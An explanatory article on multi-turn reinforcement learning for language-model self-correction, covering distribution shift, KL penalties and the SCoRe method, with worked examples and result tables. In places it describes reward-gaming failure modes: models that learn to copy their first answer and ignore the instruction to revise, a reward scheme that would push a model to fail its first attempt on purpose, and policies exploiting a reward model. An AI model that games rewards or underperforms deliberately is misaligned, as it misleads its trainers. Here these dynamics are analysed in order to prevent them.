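# Distribution shift between first and second attempts in multi-turn reinforcement learning for language models, and KL regularisation as a remedy

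## Two attempts by one model, and the penalty for leaving the base model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and making high-scoring ones more likely. AI developers use it to improve large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece, on tasks such as mathematics and programming. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, the model writes several messages in one exchange, and each message becomes part of the input to the next. In the simplest case, the model answers a problem, then reviews its answer and makes a second attempt.

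The second attempt takes the model's first answer as input, and training changes those first answers. The second attempt is therefore based on answers that the original model rarely produced. This is distribution shift, a change in the inputs a model receives. Models trained this way also often stop revising and repeat their first answer. One remedy is KL regularisation, which penalises a model for moving away from the original model's behaviour. SCoRe, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, applies an extra penalty of this kind to the first attempt.

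### A worked exchange

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a model attempts the same problem twice. The task is to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7. The model's first answer correctly reduces the product to 4 · 6 · 8 = 192 but wrongly states that 192 leaves remainder 1. The correct remainder is 3, because 192 is 3 more than 189, a multiple of 7. The model then receives a fixed instruction, used for every mathematics problem, that begins "There might be an error in the solution above" and requests a correction, if one is needed, and a rewritten solution. In its second answer, the model replaces 8 with 1 before multiplying, gets 24, and correctly finds the remainder 3.

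The same weights produce both answers. The instruction after the first answer is the same whether that answer is right or wrong, so the model has to judge for itself whether anything needs fixing. During training, a checker program scores the final answer by comparing it with the known correct one, but the checker is absent afterwards.

Other work uses a less neutral message. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) appends a line such as "Incorrect, please try again" only after a wrong answer, and ends the exchange at the first right one. The message therefore reveals that the answer was wrong, and the model never has the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one, so results from the two set-ups are not directly comparable. The two-attempt format remains in use. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), on writing code that reproduces a chart, trains on two turns and lets the model keep revising for as many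 turns as the user likes.

### Policy, reward and base model

A policy, usually written π(y | x), is the model seen as a rule that gives the probability of every possible output y for a given input x. In the first attempt, x is the problem, and in the second it is the problem, the first answer and the instruction together. The reward is the score that training is meant to raise, here typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Designers choose whether to reward only the second answer or both.

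Policy-gradient training raises the expected reward without showing the model a correct solution. The current policy writes a batch of answers, the checker scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable relative to low-scoring ones. The updated policy then writes a new batch. Kumar and colleagues use REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this family. This training is on-policy because the outputs come from the current policy, whereas offline training uses a fixed set of outputs recorded earlier.

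The base model, or reference model, is a frozen copy of the model, usually from before reinforcement learning began. It is used only for comparison, to compute the probability that the original model would have written each of the trained policy's answers.

### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence turns that comparison into one number. For a given input x it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

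where π_θ is the trained policy and π_ref the base model. For each possible output, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then average these log-ratios, weighting each by how often the trained policy produces that output. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a base model chooses between two answers with equal probability, and training moves the choice to 90/10. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. At 100/0, it is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

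The order of the two distributions matters. Averaging over the base model's outputs instead gives about 0.51 nats for the 90/10 policy and infinity for the 100/0 policy, because the latter has dropped an answer that the base model still gives. The version in the formula, called reverse KL, penalises dropping old outputs less, but it grows large when the trained policy often produces text to which the base model assigns a very low probability.

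Nobody can compute the sum exactly for a real language model, since it runs over infinitely many possible texts. Practitioners instead sample answers from the trained policy and average their log-ratios. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that this estimate is right on average but noisy. In the 90/10 example, nine samples in ten give +0.59 and the tenth gives −1.61, so an unlucky small batch can yield a negative estimate, although the true divergence is never negative. A model generates text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, so the log-ratio of an answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Amini and colleagues use this to compute the divergence over the next token exactly at each position and add up the results, which never increases the variance.

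### Reward minus penalty

The standard objective subtracts the divergence from the reward:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

The penalty weight β may stay constant or change automatically during training. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually give the score once, at the end of the answer, and spread the penalty over the tokens.

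The two-answer example shows how β affects the best policy. If one of the two answers is right, the base model earns 0.5 on average. Moving to 90/10 adds 0.4 to the expected reward and incurs a penalty of 0.37β. At β = 1 the gain barely exceeds the penalty, and the best policy is milder, at about 73/27. At β = 0.455 the best policy is exactly 90/10. At β = 0.1 the best policy is right more than 99.99% of the time. These figures follow from the general result that the ideal policy multiplies the base model's probability for each output by exp(r/β) and rescales. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, describes this as tilting the base model towards high-reward responses. With a right/wrong reward, the tilt multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β).

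The penalty was first used in language-model training to guard against bad rewards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a policy using a reward model, a second network that predicts which of several texts people will prefer. The reward model is reliable only on text like its training examples, so a policy that produces very different text can get high scores for poor writing. The penalty kept the policy within the range where the reward model was reliable. It also preserved some variety in the outputs and, in the tasks that rewarded style alone, kept the text coherent and on topic.

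A checker that compares final answers leaves much less room for that sort of exploitation, and many recent recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training. But another argument for the penalty still applies. Dymetman (2026) observes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a right/wrong reward gives the same score to all policies that are always right. He gives a toy model with five outputs, three of which are valid and have probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 under the base model. A policy that always produces the first valid output earns a perfect score, as does one that keeps all three in their original proportions. The first policy's divergence from the base model is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, while the second's is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Even a tiny penalty breaks the tie in favour of the policy nearest the base model.

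It is less certain how far this applies to real networks, because the argument assumes that training can reach the ideal distribution. Dymetman himself argues that when it cannot, lowering β tends to push the policy towards a few valid outputs. Ties of this kind still matter for self-correction. If only the second answer is rewarded, a model can earn the same full reward by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and copying it.

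### The divergence of a whole transcript

With two attempts the penalty can cover the first answer, the second, or the whole transcript. A simple identity, the chain rule, connects them. Write y₁ and y₂ for the two answers and p for the instruction. The probability of a transcript is the probability of the first answer times that of the second given everything before it:

$$\pi(y_1, y_2 \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1, p).$$

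The instruction is fixed, so it contributes nothing to the ratio between the two models. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over transcripts from the trained policy gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{transcript}} = \mathrm{KL}_{1}(x) + \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\mathrm{KL}_{2}(x, y_1, p)\big].$$

Here KL₁ compares the two models' first attempts at the problem, and KL₂ compares their second attempts after a particular first answer. The last term averages KL₂ over first answers from the trained policy, so first answers that only the base model would have written have no weight.

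Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, prove the identity for any number of turns, including exchanges in which a person or a tool replies at random. These replies add nothing to the divergence because, after the same history, they have the same probabilities whichever model is talking. Two objectives that are written differently therefore have the same penalty. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, subtract a weighted sum of per-turn divergences, whereas Mu and colleagues subtract the weighted divergence of the whole transcript. Both formulas use one weight for all turns, but the identity doesn't require this, and a designer can also penalise change in the first attempt more heavily than in the second.

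### Accuracy, gain and the two kinds of change

The correction gain is second-attempt accuracy minus first-attempt accuracy, in percentage points. It equals the share of problems that go from wrong to right between the attempts minus the share that go from right to wrong, because Kumar and colleagues define both rates as shares of all problems.

The base model for mathematics, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was tested on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. It scored 52.6% on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second, a drop of 11.2 points. On the second attempt, it corrected 23 wrong answers (4.6% of the problems) but changed 79 right answers to wrong ones (15.8%).

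These shares are fractions of all problems, so they are not success rates. The model corrected about 10% of its 237 wrong first answers (the paper's text gives 9.5%) and changed 30% of its 263 right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems corrected depends on both how well the model corrects answers and how many wrong answers it started with. The gain also depends on both. It can be zero because the model never changes an answer, or because it corrects as many answers as it makes wrong.

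### Shift and drift

In the two-attempt setting, distribution shift is a change in the first answers that the second attempt depends on. Drift is the distance between the trained policy and the base model on the same input. The chain rule splits the total KL divergence from the base model into one term for each attempt. KL₁ measures drift in the model's first answers to a problem, which causes the distribution shift. KL₂ measures drift in how the model revises a given first answer.

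An invented example shows how the effects of the two differ. Suppose each problem has only two possible answers. The base model is right half the time on its first attempt. On its second, it repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. Training may change the first attempt, the repair rate, or both, while the spoiling rate stays at 10%.

| Case | First attempt right | Wrong answers repaired | Second attempt right | Correction gain (points) | KL of first attempt (nats) | Expected KL of second attempt (nats) |
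|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 20% | 55% | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| First attempt changes | 90% | 20% | 83% | −7 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Repair changes | 50% | 60% | 75% | +25 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Both change | 90% | 60% | 87% | −3 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

In the second row, the model treats every given first answer exactly as before, so the shift in first answers alone lowers the gain from +5 to −7. A falling gain is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the ability to revise, and the row with the best final accuracy also has a negative gain. In the last column, the same tripling of the repair rate incurs a penalty of 0.19 nats when half of the first answers are wrong, but 0.04 when a tenth are. Behaviour on inputs that have become rare thus has little effect on the second-attempt penalty. It also has little effect on the reward, because with a fifth as many wrong first answers, on-policy training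 gives the model a fifth as many chances to practise repair.

This problem predates language models. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied programs that learn to steer a car or play a video game by copying an expert. An early mistake takes such a program into situations the expert never faced, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. A learner that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε errors over T steps, compared with Tε if it faced only those situations. Their remedy was to let the learner act, collect the situations it reached, and have the expert label them.

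An experimenter has to hold the inputs fixed to tell shift from drift in a trained model. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, for models that act over many turns with feedback from an environment. They gathered intermediate states in equal numbers from the base model's runs and the trained model's, then sampled 16 next actions from each model in every state. The trained model completed more tasks overall, but on identical inputs it chose the better action in only 46.8% of states in a coding task and 42.8% in a grid game called FrozenLake. When the experimenters inserted a wrong action just before the comparison, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. They measured the quality of actions, not KL divergence, and the environment's feedback makes the task easier than unaided self-review. Still, the trained model's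 advantage depended heavily on which inputs the experimenters chose, and a test of how a model revises someone else's mistakes may be a poor guide to how it revises its own.

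## 2022 to 2024: training on recorded corrections, and why it failed on the model's own mistakes

Asking a language model to check its work often lowered its accuracy. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again using the review. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5% over two rounds. The GPT-4 figures come from a sample of 200 questions, so the first drop amounts to eight questions. The size of the drop also depended on how the review request was worded, but none of the three wordings they tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 raised accuracy above that of the first answer.

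Earlier papers had reported gains from much the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the use of correct labels, which let the experimenters stop the exchange as soon as the model was right. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K with the labels, but slipped to 74.7% without them. The labels kept correct answers from being revised, and the models could not do this on their own. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. All of these models date from 2023 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

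If prompting does not produce useful revision, examples of good revision might. Two methods from 2022 supplied most of the ingredients.

### Making examples of correction

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights to make a recorded target text more probable after a given input. For self-correction, the input contains a problem, a first answer and an instruction to revise, and the target is a better second answer. Such transcripts are rare in ordinary text, so researchers create them.

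*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model write out its reasoning for many questions, then fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer. The fine-tuned model produced the next training set, but each round of fine-tuning started again from the original weights. When the model got a question wrong, it was shown the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it, and the result was added to the training set with the hint removed. Filtering by correctness is a crude form of policy gradient, since only reasoning that reaches the right answer contributes to the update, and all of it counts in full.

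Kumar and colleagues adapted STaR, which originally dealt with single answers, to two attempts. They prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash for many two-attempt transcripts on MATH problems, kept those in which a wrong first answer was followed by a right second one, and fine-tuned on them, for three rounds.

The other recipe doesn't need the model to have corrected anything. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, sampled many outputs for each problem and paired worse ones with better ones. They then drew training pairs with probability

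$$P(y, y') \propto \exp\big(a\,[v(y') - v(y)] + b\,s(y, y')\big),$$

where y is the worse output, y′ the better one, v a score such as correctness, and s a measure of similarity. The weights a and b favour large improvements and small edits respectively. A separate model, the corrector, learned to turn y into y′, and its own outputs joined the pool for later rounds. With GPT-Neo, a small open model, as both generator and corrector, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 8.57% to 21.26%. It reached 24.22% when the corrector saw only wrong drafts. The difference of 2.96 points is the share of problems on which the corrector spoiled a right draft, about a third of all the right drafts there were.

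Kumar and colleagues called their single-model version Pair-SFT and ran one round of fine-tuning. It joins a wrong response to a right response to the same problem and treats the second as a correction of the first, even if the model did not write it as one. In the two-model design, the generator stays frozen while the corrector learns, so the distribution of the generator's mistakes does not change. In Pair-SFT, the same weights produce both the first answers and the corrections, so training can change which mistakes the model makes.

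### Results on 500 problems

Kumar and colleagues tested each model on 500 MATH problems. They also trained a variant of each method with added correct-to-correct pairs, in which both answers are right, to discourage needless changes. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Training data | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Correction gain (points) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
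|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 23 of 237 (10%) | 79 of 263 (30%) |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 27 of 223 (12%) | 98 of 277 (35%) |
| STaR with correct-to-correct pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 13 of 232 (6%) | 11 of 268 (4%) |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 27 of 238 (11%) | 18 of 262 (7%) |
| Pair-SFT with correct-to-correct pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0 of 225 | 0 of 275 |

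Neither method taught the model much about repairing mistakes. Pair-SFT raised the gain by 13 points, from −11.2 to +1.8, but 12.2 of those points came from spoiling fewer right answers. It repaired only four more problems than the base model. The positive gain could also be due to chance. Pair-SFT repaired 27 answers and spoiled 18, and 45 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly nearly a quarter of the time.

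STaR increased the loss in accuracy between the first and second attempts from the base model's 11.2 points to 14.2. Every example in its training set starts from a wrong answer, so none shows a right answer being left alone, and the trained model changed more than a third of its right first answers to wrong ones. About a third of the extra loss arises because a model with more right first answers has more to lose. With a first-attempt accuracy of 55.4% and the base model's rates of repairing and spoiling answers, the loss would be 12.3 points. Pair-SFT's examples also start only from wrong answers, but it spoiled just 7% of its right ones, so the lack of right first answers in the data can't be the whole explanation.

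Training on correct-to-correct pairs stopped the models from changing correct answers to wrong ones, but it also nearly stopped them from revising at all. STaR corrected half as many wrong answers as before, and Pair-SFT's second attempt did not change the correctness of any of the 500 answers.

Comparing these methods with the base model's loss of 11.2 points exaggerates their benefit. The instruction tells the model that there might be an error "because of lack of understanding of the question", which encourages it to change its answer. With Self-Refine, a prompting procedure in which the model criticises its answer before rewriting it, the same untrained model fell only from 52.8% to 51.8%. Measured against that one-point loss, Pair-SFT's improvement in the gain between attempts is 2.8 points rather than 13.

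### The same problems with two sets of first answers

To see why Pair-SFT gained so little, Kumar and colleagues tracked its corrections to two sets of first answers during training. The initial model wrote one fixed set before fine-tuning, and the model being trained wrote the other as training went on.

On the fixed answers, the share of problems that went from wrong to right rose during training, and it rose slightly even for validation problems. On the learner's own first answers to validation problems, the share fell substantially. Poor generalisation to new problems cannot explain the difference, because the model had not trained on the problems in either validation curve. The curves differ in who wrote the first answers, and the learner was getting better at correcting those written by an earlier version of the model.

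Because this measure is a share of all problems, it also falls when the model makes fewer mistakes on its first attempt. That effect was probably small here, since first-attempt accuracy on the test problems was 52.4% for Pair-SFT and 52.6% for the base model. On those 500 problems, the finished model repaired slightly more of its own answers than the base model did (27 against 23), which is hard to reconcile with the substantial decline during training. A different set of problems or a different checkpoint might explain the mismatch. The direction of the contrast between the two curves is better evidence than the size of the decline.

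Selection is one possible cause of such a contrast. Fine-tuning makes correct solutions more probable as second answers, and the same weights produce the first answer. Where the model has learned a better method, it may therefore use it on the first attempt, leaving no mistake to correct on the second. Its remaining mistakes are then mostly ones it cannot correct, whereas the fixed set still contains the old mistakes that it can. If this happened, new mistakes must have replaced the ones the model stopped making, because first-attempt accuracy did not rise.

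Programming tasks gave a similar contrast. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They then tested it on MBPP-R, which supplies faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, and asks for repairs. Pair-SFT raised the success rate from 47.3% to 59.8%. They also tested whether the model could correct its own programs on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The base model's success rate rose by 3.0 percentage points between attempts, while the Pair-SFT model's fell by 1.8. The Pair-SFT model repaired 7 of its 72 wrong programs, compared with 13 of 76 for the base model.

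The two tests differ in more than who wrote the first program. They also use different problems, MBPP-R contains no correct programs that a revision could break, and the HumanEval counts are small. Still, the learner's skill at repairing another model's code did not carry over to its own, and anyone who had looked only at MBPP-R would have concluded that the training worked.

### How much the models rewrote

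The accuracy figures don't show how much a model changed its solution, because it can rewrite the whole text and keep the same final answer. Kumar and colleagues therefore measured the edit distance between the two attempts, which is the number of small insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and divided it by their combined length. A ratio of zero means that the model copied its first answer word for word.

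The base model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer. The fine-tuned models mostly made small edits and often made none, though Pair-SFT edited somewhat more than STaR. The STaR model in this comparison is the variant with correct-to-correct pairs. Plain STaR could not have been mostly copying its answers, because it changed 98 right answers to wrong ones.

A small edit can be enough to correct an answer, as replacing an 8 with a 1 was in the worked exchange about remainders. The edit ratios point to behaviour collapse because the model also corrected so few of its wrong answers.

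STaR's ratios looked much the same on training transcripts and on new problems, so the model was reproducing the pattern in its data, which was mostly to leave the text alone. Pair-SFT's ratios differed between the two, which Kumar and colleagues took to mean that its editing habits did not transfer well to new problems. Collapse is thus clearest in the two variants with correct-to-correct pairs, and distribution shift is clearest in plain Pair-SFT.

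### How training and use come apart

Written as an objective, training on recorded corrections maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \text{recorded}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_2^{*} \mid x, y_1, p)\big],$$

where y₁ is a recorded first answer, p the instruction and y₂* the chosen correction. In use, what counts is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\text{probability that the second answer is right after } y_1\big].$$

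The first average is taken over stored first answers, and the second over the first answers the trained policy now writes. These answers differ for two reasons. First, the recipe selects which answers to store, and both STaR and Pair-SFT store only wrong ones, although more than half of the model's first answers are right. Second, training changes the policy's first answers, because the weights that learn the correction also produce the first answer. Adding correct-to-correct pairs fixes the first problem but not the second, because the policy keeps changing throughout training while the stored answers stay the same.

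Imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's recorded actions, has the same gap. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that its compounding errors over T steps are bounded by T²ε, where ε is the program's error rate per step in the situations the expert encountered.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally derives how a learner's errors accumulate. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step until its first error, and then errs at every later step. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), making T − t + 1 of the T steps bad. Summing over t gives an expected total of roughly εT²/2 bad steps when ε is small, T is large and εT is well below 1. With ε = 1%, the expected number of bad steps is 0.03 over two steps, 0.53 over ten and 37 over a hundred. If the learner recovered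 immediately after each error, the expected numbers would be 0.02, 0.1 and 1.

The quadratic growth doesn't matter much over two attempts, but it becomes relevant when a model acts over dozens of turns. Its cause, the gap between the inputs in the recordings and the inputs that the learner creates, is present even with two attempts.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation can achieve linear rather than quadratic growth when the expert is deterministic, one set of parameters serves all steps, the learner's class of policies includes the expert, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual loss for language models. Without further assumptions, letting the learner query the expert during training cannot improve on that. So not every offline method is bound to fail, but the result does not apply to Pair-SFT because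 it assumes recordings of one expert acting from start to finish. Pair-SFT's transcripts combine responses selected for being wrong with responses selected for being right, which no single expert would produce.

### Training on the learner's own attempts

One way to close the gap is to train the steps in order. Forward training, which Ross and colleagues describe as an earlier algorithm, gives each step its own policy and trains it on the situations that the finished policies for earlier steps produce. With two attempts, this means training the first-attempt model, freezing it, and then training a second model on its answers. The separate corrector of Welleck and colleagues is close to this design, which helps explain why it could work. This approach requires training and running a second model.

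Ross and colleagues proposed their own remedy, DAgger, in which the expert labels the situations that the learner reaches. Each round, it retrains a single policy on all the examples gathered so far. The number of extra errors then grows as uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own situations and u is the most extra errors that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. When recovery is quick, u is a small constant and the errors grow linearly with T, but when a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. Self-correction is a favourable case, since a wrong first answer does not prevent a right second one.

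DAgger needs an expert to supply corrections, whereas a checker can only assess answers. *Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RISE, a method with two substitutes for the expert. The current model attempts a problem several times in sequence. For each attempt, either a stronger model writes an improved answer, or the current model samples 16 candidates and the checker picks the best. Fine-tuning then weights each example by an exponential of its reward relative to the average over attempts at the same problem. As in DAgger, later rounds train on all the data collected so far. On GSM8K, training on improvements to the model's own attempts worked better than training on expert data alone, as the account of mismatched inputs predicts.

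With a stronger model as teacher, the gains were large. After two rounds, Llama-2-7B answered 37.3% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first turn and 55.0% after five turns. These figures are not comparable with those for Gemini, because RISE's example instruction states that the previous answer is incorrect, and the five-turn score is a majority vote over all the answers so far. Without any revision, a majority vote over five independent first answers from the same model scored 51.0%, so revising added four points on that comparison.

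When the learner had to supply its own corrections, training added little or nothing to the gain from revising. Llama-3-8B gained 8.2 points over five turns after one round of training, compared with 7.2 before training. A vote over five independent answers from the trained model scored 80.7%, while revising reached 73.8%. For Mistral-7B, the paper reports a gain of 6.6 points after training, but the accuracies it lists, 36.8% and 39.5%, differ by only 2.7 points, compared with a gain of 5.3 before training. Qu and colleagues had the computing resources for only one round in this setting and expected more rounds to help.

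Training on fresh data from the learner makes the training inputs match those the model receives in use. The 2026 method DRIFT instead reweights recorded data. But even with matched inputs, the model can learn to copy its first answer. If the base Gemini model repeated its first answers, its second-attempt accuracy would rise from 41.4% to 52.6% without any skill at finding errors. If it stopped spoiling right answers and kept making its 23 repairs, it would reach 57.2%, but it would have to tell right answers from wrong ones. Copying gives 11.2 of those 15.8 points and is much easier to learn. Kumar and colleagues concluded that on-policy data can fix distribution shift but not behaviour collapse, and their first trial of on-policy reinforcement learning collapsed in the same way.

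## September 2024: SCoRe holds the first attempt close to the base model

Before designing SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), Kumar and colleagues tried the simplest form of on-policy training for two attempts. They had the model answer each training problem twice and rewarded only the second answer, so they expected the gap between the attempts to widen.

Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model changed its answer less and less often. Aviral Kumar, one of the two lead authors, told VentureBeat that the model "learned to simply ignore the instruction to self-correct". Training did not directly reward first answers, so their improvement must have come through the weights that the two attempts share.

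### Two ways to earn full marks

Let a₁ be first-attempt accuracy, c the share of wrong first answers that the model repairs, and s the share of right ones that it spoils. Second-attempt accuracy is then

$$a_2 = a_1(1-s) + (1-a_1)\,c.$$

Kumar and colleagues attribute the collapse to the existence of two strategies that score equally well on the training problems. A model can reach a₂ = 1 by correcting every wrong first answer and keeping every right one, whatever its first-attempt accuracy, or by answering every problem correctly the first time and repeating itself, in which case c has no effect on the score. Only the first strategy teaches the model to correct itself on new problems. They compare this to a known failure in meta-learning, where a system that should learn each new task from a few examples ignores the examples and memorises the training tasks instead.

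The tie is exact only at perfect accuracy, and training ended far short of that, so the explanation must also cover why the model drifts towards copying along the way. The formula gives part of the reason. Raising c by one point adds 1 − a₁ points to a₂, which is 0.47 points at the base model's first-attempt accuracy of 52.6% but only 0.1 at 90%. Lowering s by one point adds a₁ points, so as first attempts become more accurate, the reward increasingly favours leaving them unchanged.

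SCoRe's learning algorithm comes from *Back to Basics* (2024), in which Ahmadian and colleagues apply REINFORCE to language models. In the leave-one-out form of REINFORCE, the model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and the algorithm compares the reward of each with the average of the others. If the model nearly always copies its first answer, its transcripts go from right to right or from wrong to wrong. None contains a repair that could beat the average, so the updates don't teach the model how to make one. In the preprint, Kumar and colleagues add that the base model's edit sizes are already heavily skewed before training, which makes this collapse more likely.

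### Stage I: reward the second attempt, penalise change in the first

SCoRe has two training stages. Stage I rewards only the second answer, and it adds a strict KL penalty on the first. With KL₁ for drift in the first attempt and KL₂ for drift in the second, as in the chain rule, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_2)\big] - (\beta_1+\beta_2)\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}_1\big] - \beta_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}_2\big].$$

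The general weight β₁ is 0.01 and covers both attempts. The first-attempt weight β₂ is 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code.

SCoRe constrains the second attempt only lightly. One nat of drift from the base model there lowers the reward by as much as a one-point drop in second-attempt percentage accuracy. In the first attempt, one nat of drift lowers the reward by as much as an 11-point drop in the mathematics run and a 26-point drop in the code run.

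When the first attempt is held close to the base model, the two strategies no longer earn equal reward. If a₁ stays at the base model's level, a policy that copies can't score above that level, and any further reward has to come from repairs. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint looks wasteful, since a better first answer would be a better starting point for revision. They accept this because Stage I only prepares the model for Stage II, by producing a policy whose second attempts vary and often succeed, so that later training has repairs to reinforce. In their training curves, the gap between the attempts grew much larger in Stage I than under ordinary two-attempt training, and the model kept proposing different second answers.

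The objective does not fully describe the training, because the updates leave out part of its gradient. The full policy gradient of the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y_2)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x) + \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1,p)\big)\Big].$$

The first term makes a first answer more probable when a correct second answer follows it. That includes correct first answers that the model then repeats, so the term encourages the strategy that SCoRe is meant to avoid. Kumar and colleagues drop it and credit each attempt only with its own reward. In reinforcement-learning terms, they use a discount factor of zero, so a later reward doesn't count towards an earlier action.

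In Stage I, the first answer is not rewarded for being correct or for leading to a correct revision. The KL penalty is the only training signal applied to it directly. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), leave-one-out training usually applies such a penalty by adding up the log-ratios of all the tokens in an answer and subtracting the weighted total from that answer's reward. At the start of training, the trained model and the base model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the penalty has no effect. Updates aimed at the second answer then change the shared weights, which also shifts the first answers, and the penalty pulls them back. Ordinary two-attempt training has the same side effect, but only the small general penalty opposes it.

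### Stage II: reward both attempts, with a bonus for progress

Stage II starts from the Stage I model and rewards both answers. It drops the strict penalty, leaving only the general penalty, weighted at 0.01, on each attempt. The first attempt is therefore held close to the base model only during Stage I. It had clearly moved away by the end of training on MATH, when it was 7.4 points more accurate than the base model's first attempt.

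Rewarding both answers would bring back the pull towards copying, so Kumar and colleagues add a bonus to the second attempt's reward:

$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

The bonus is +10 for correcting a wrong answer, −10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and zero if correctness does not change. Adding the ordinary rewards gives four cases.

| First answer → second answer | Credited to the first attempt | Credited to the second attempt |
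|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1 | 1 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −10 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | 11 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |

On average, the bonus has the same effect as multiplying the second attempt's reward by 11. In the table, a right second answer earns 11 more than a wrong one, whether the first answer was right (1 against −10) or wrong (11 against 0). Once the first answer is fixed, subtracting 10r(x, y₁) lowers the score of every possible second answer equally, and such a constant cancels out of the average policy gradient. The second attempt therefore influences the shared weights far more than the first, and the general penalty on it becomes even weaker relative to its reward. Kumar and colleagues describe the bonus as a reward for progress, which concentrates learning on the transcripts where correctness changes. The subtraction does affect individual updates, because it gives transcripts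 with no change in correctness a score near zero, and this may make learning less noisy.

SCoRe has to credit each attempt separately because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 in total, whereas two right answers earn 2. A model that received the total for both attempts would do best by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, warn of the same danger when training rewards only the difference between the attempts. In SCoRe, the first attempt always receives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model has no incentive to fail it deliberately.

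Kumar and colleagues tested shared credit in ordinary two-attempt training, with a discount factor of 0.8 and α = 1. The first attempt's credit is then 0.2r(x, y₁) + 1.6r(x, y₂), so most of it depends on whether the second answer is right, and a right first answer that the model copies receives full credit. The model again collapsed into copying. Because α was also a tenth of its usual value, we can't tell from this test which of the two settings caused the collapse.

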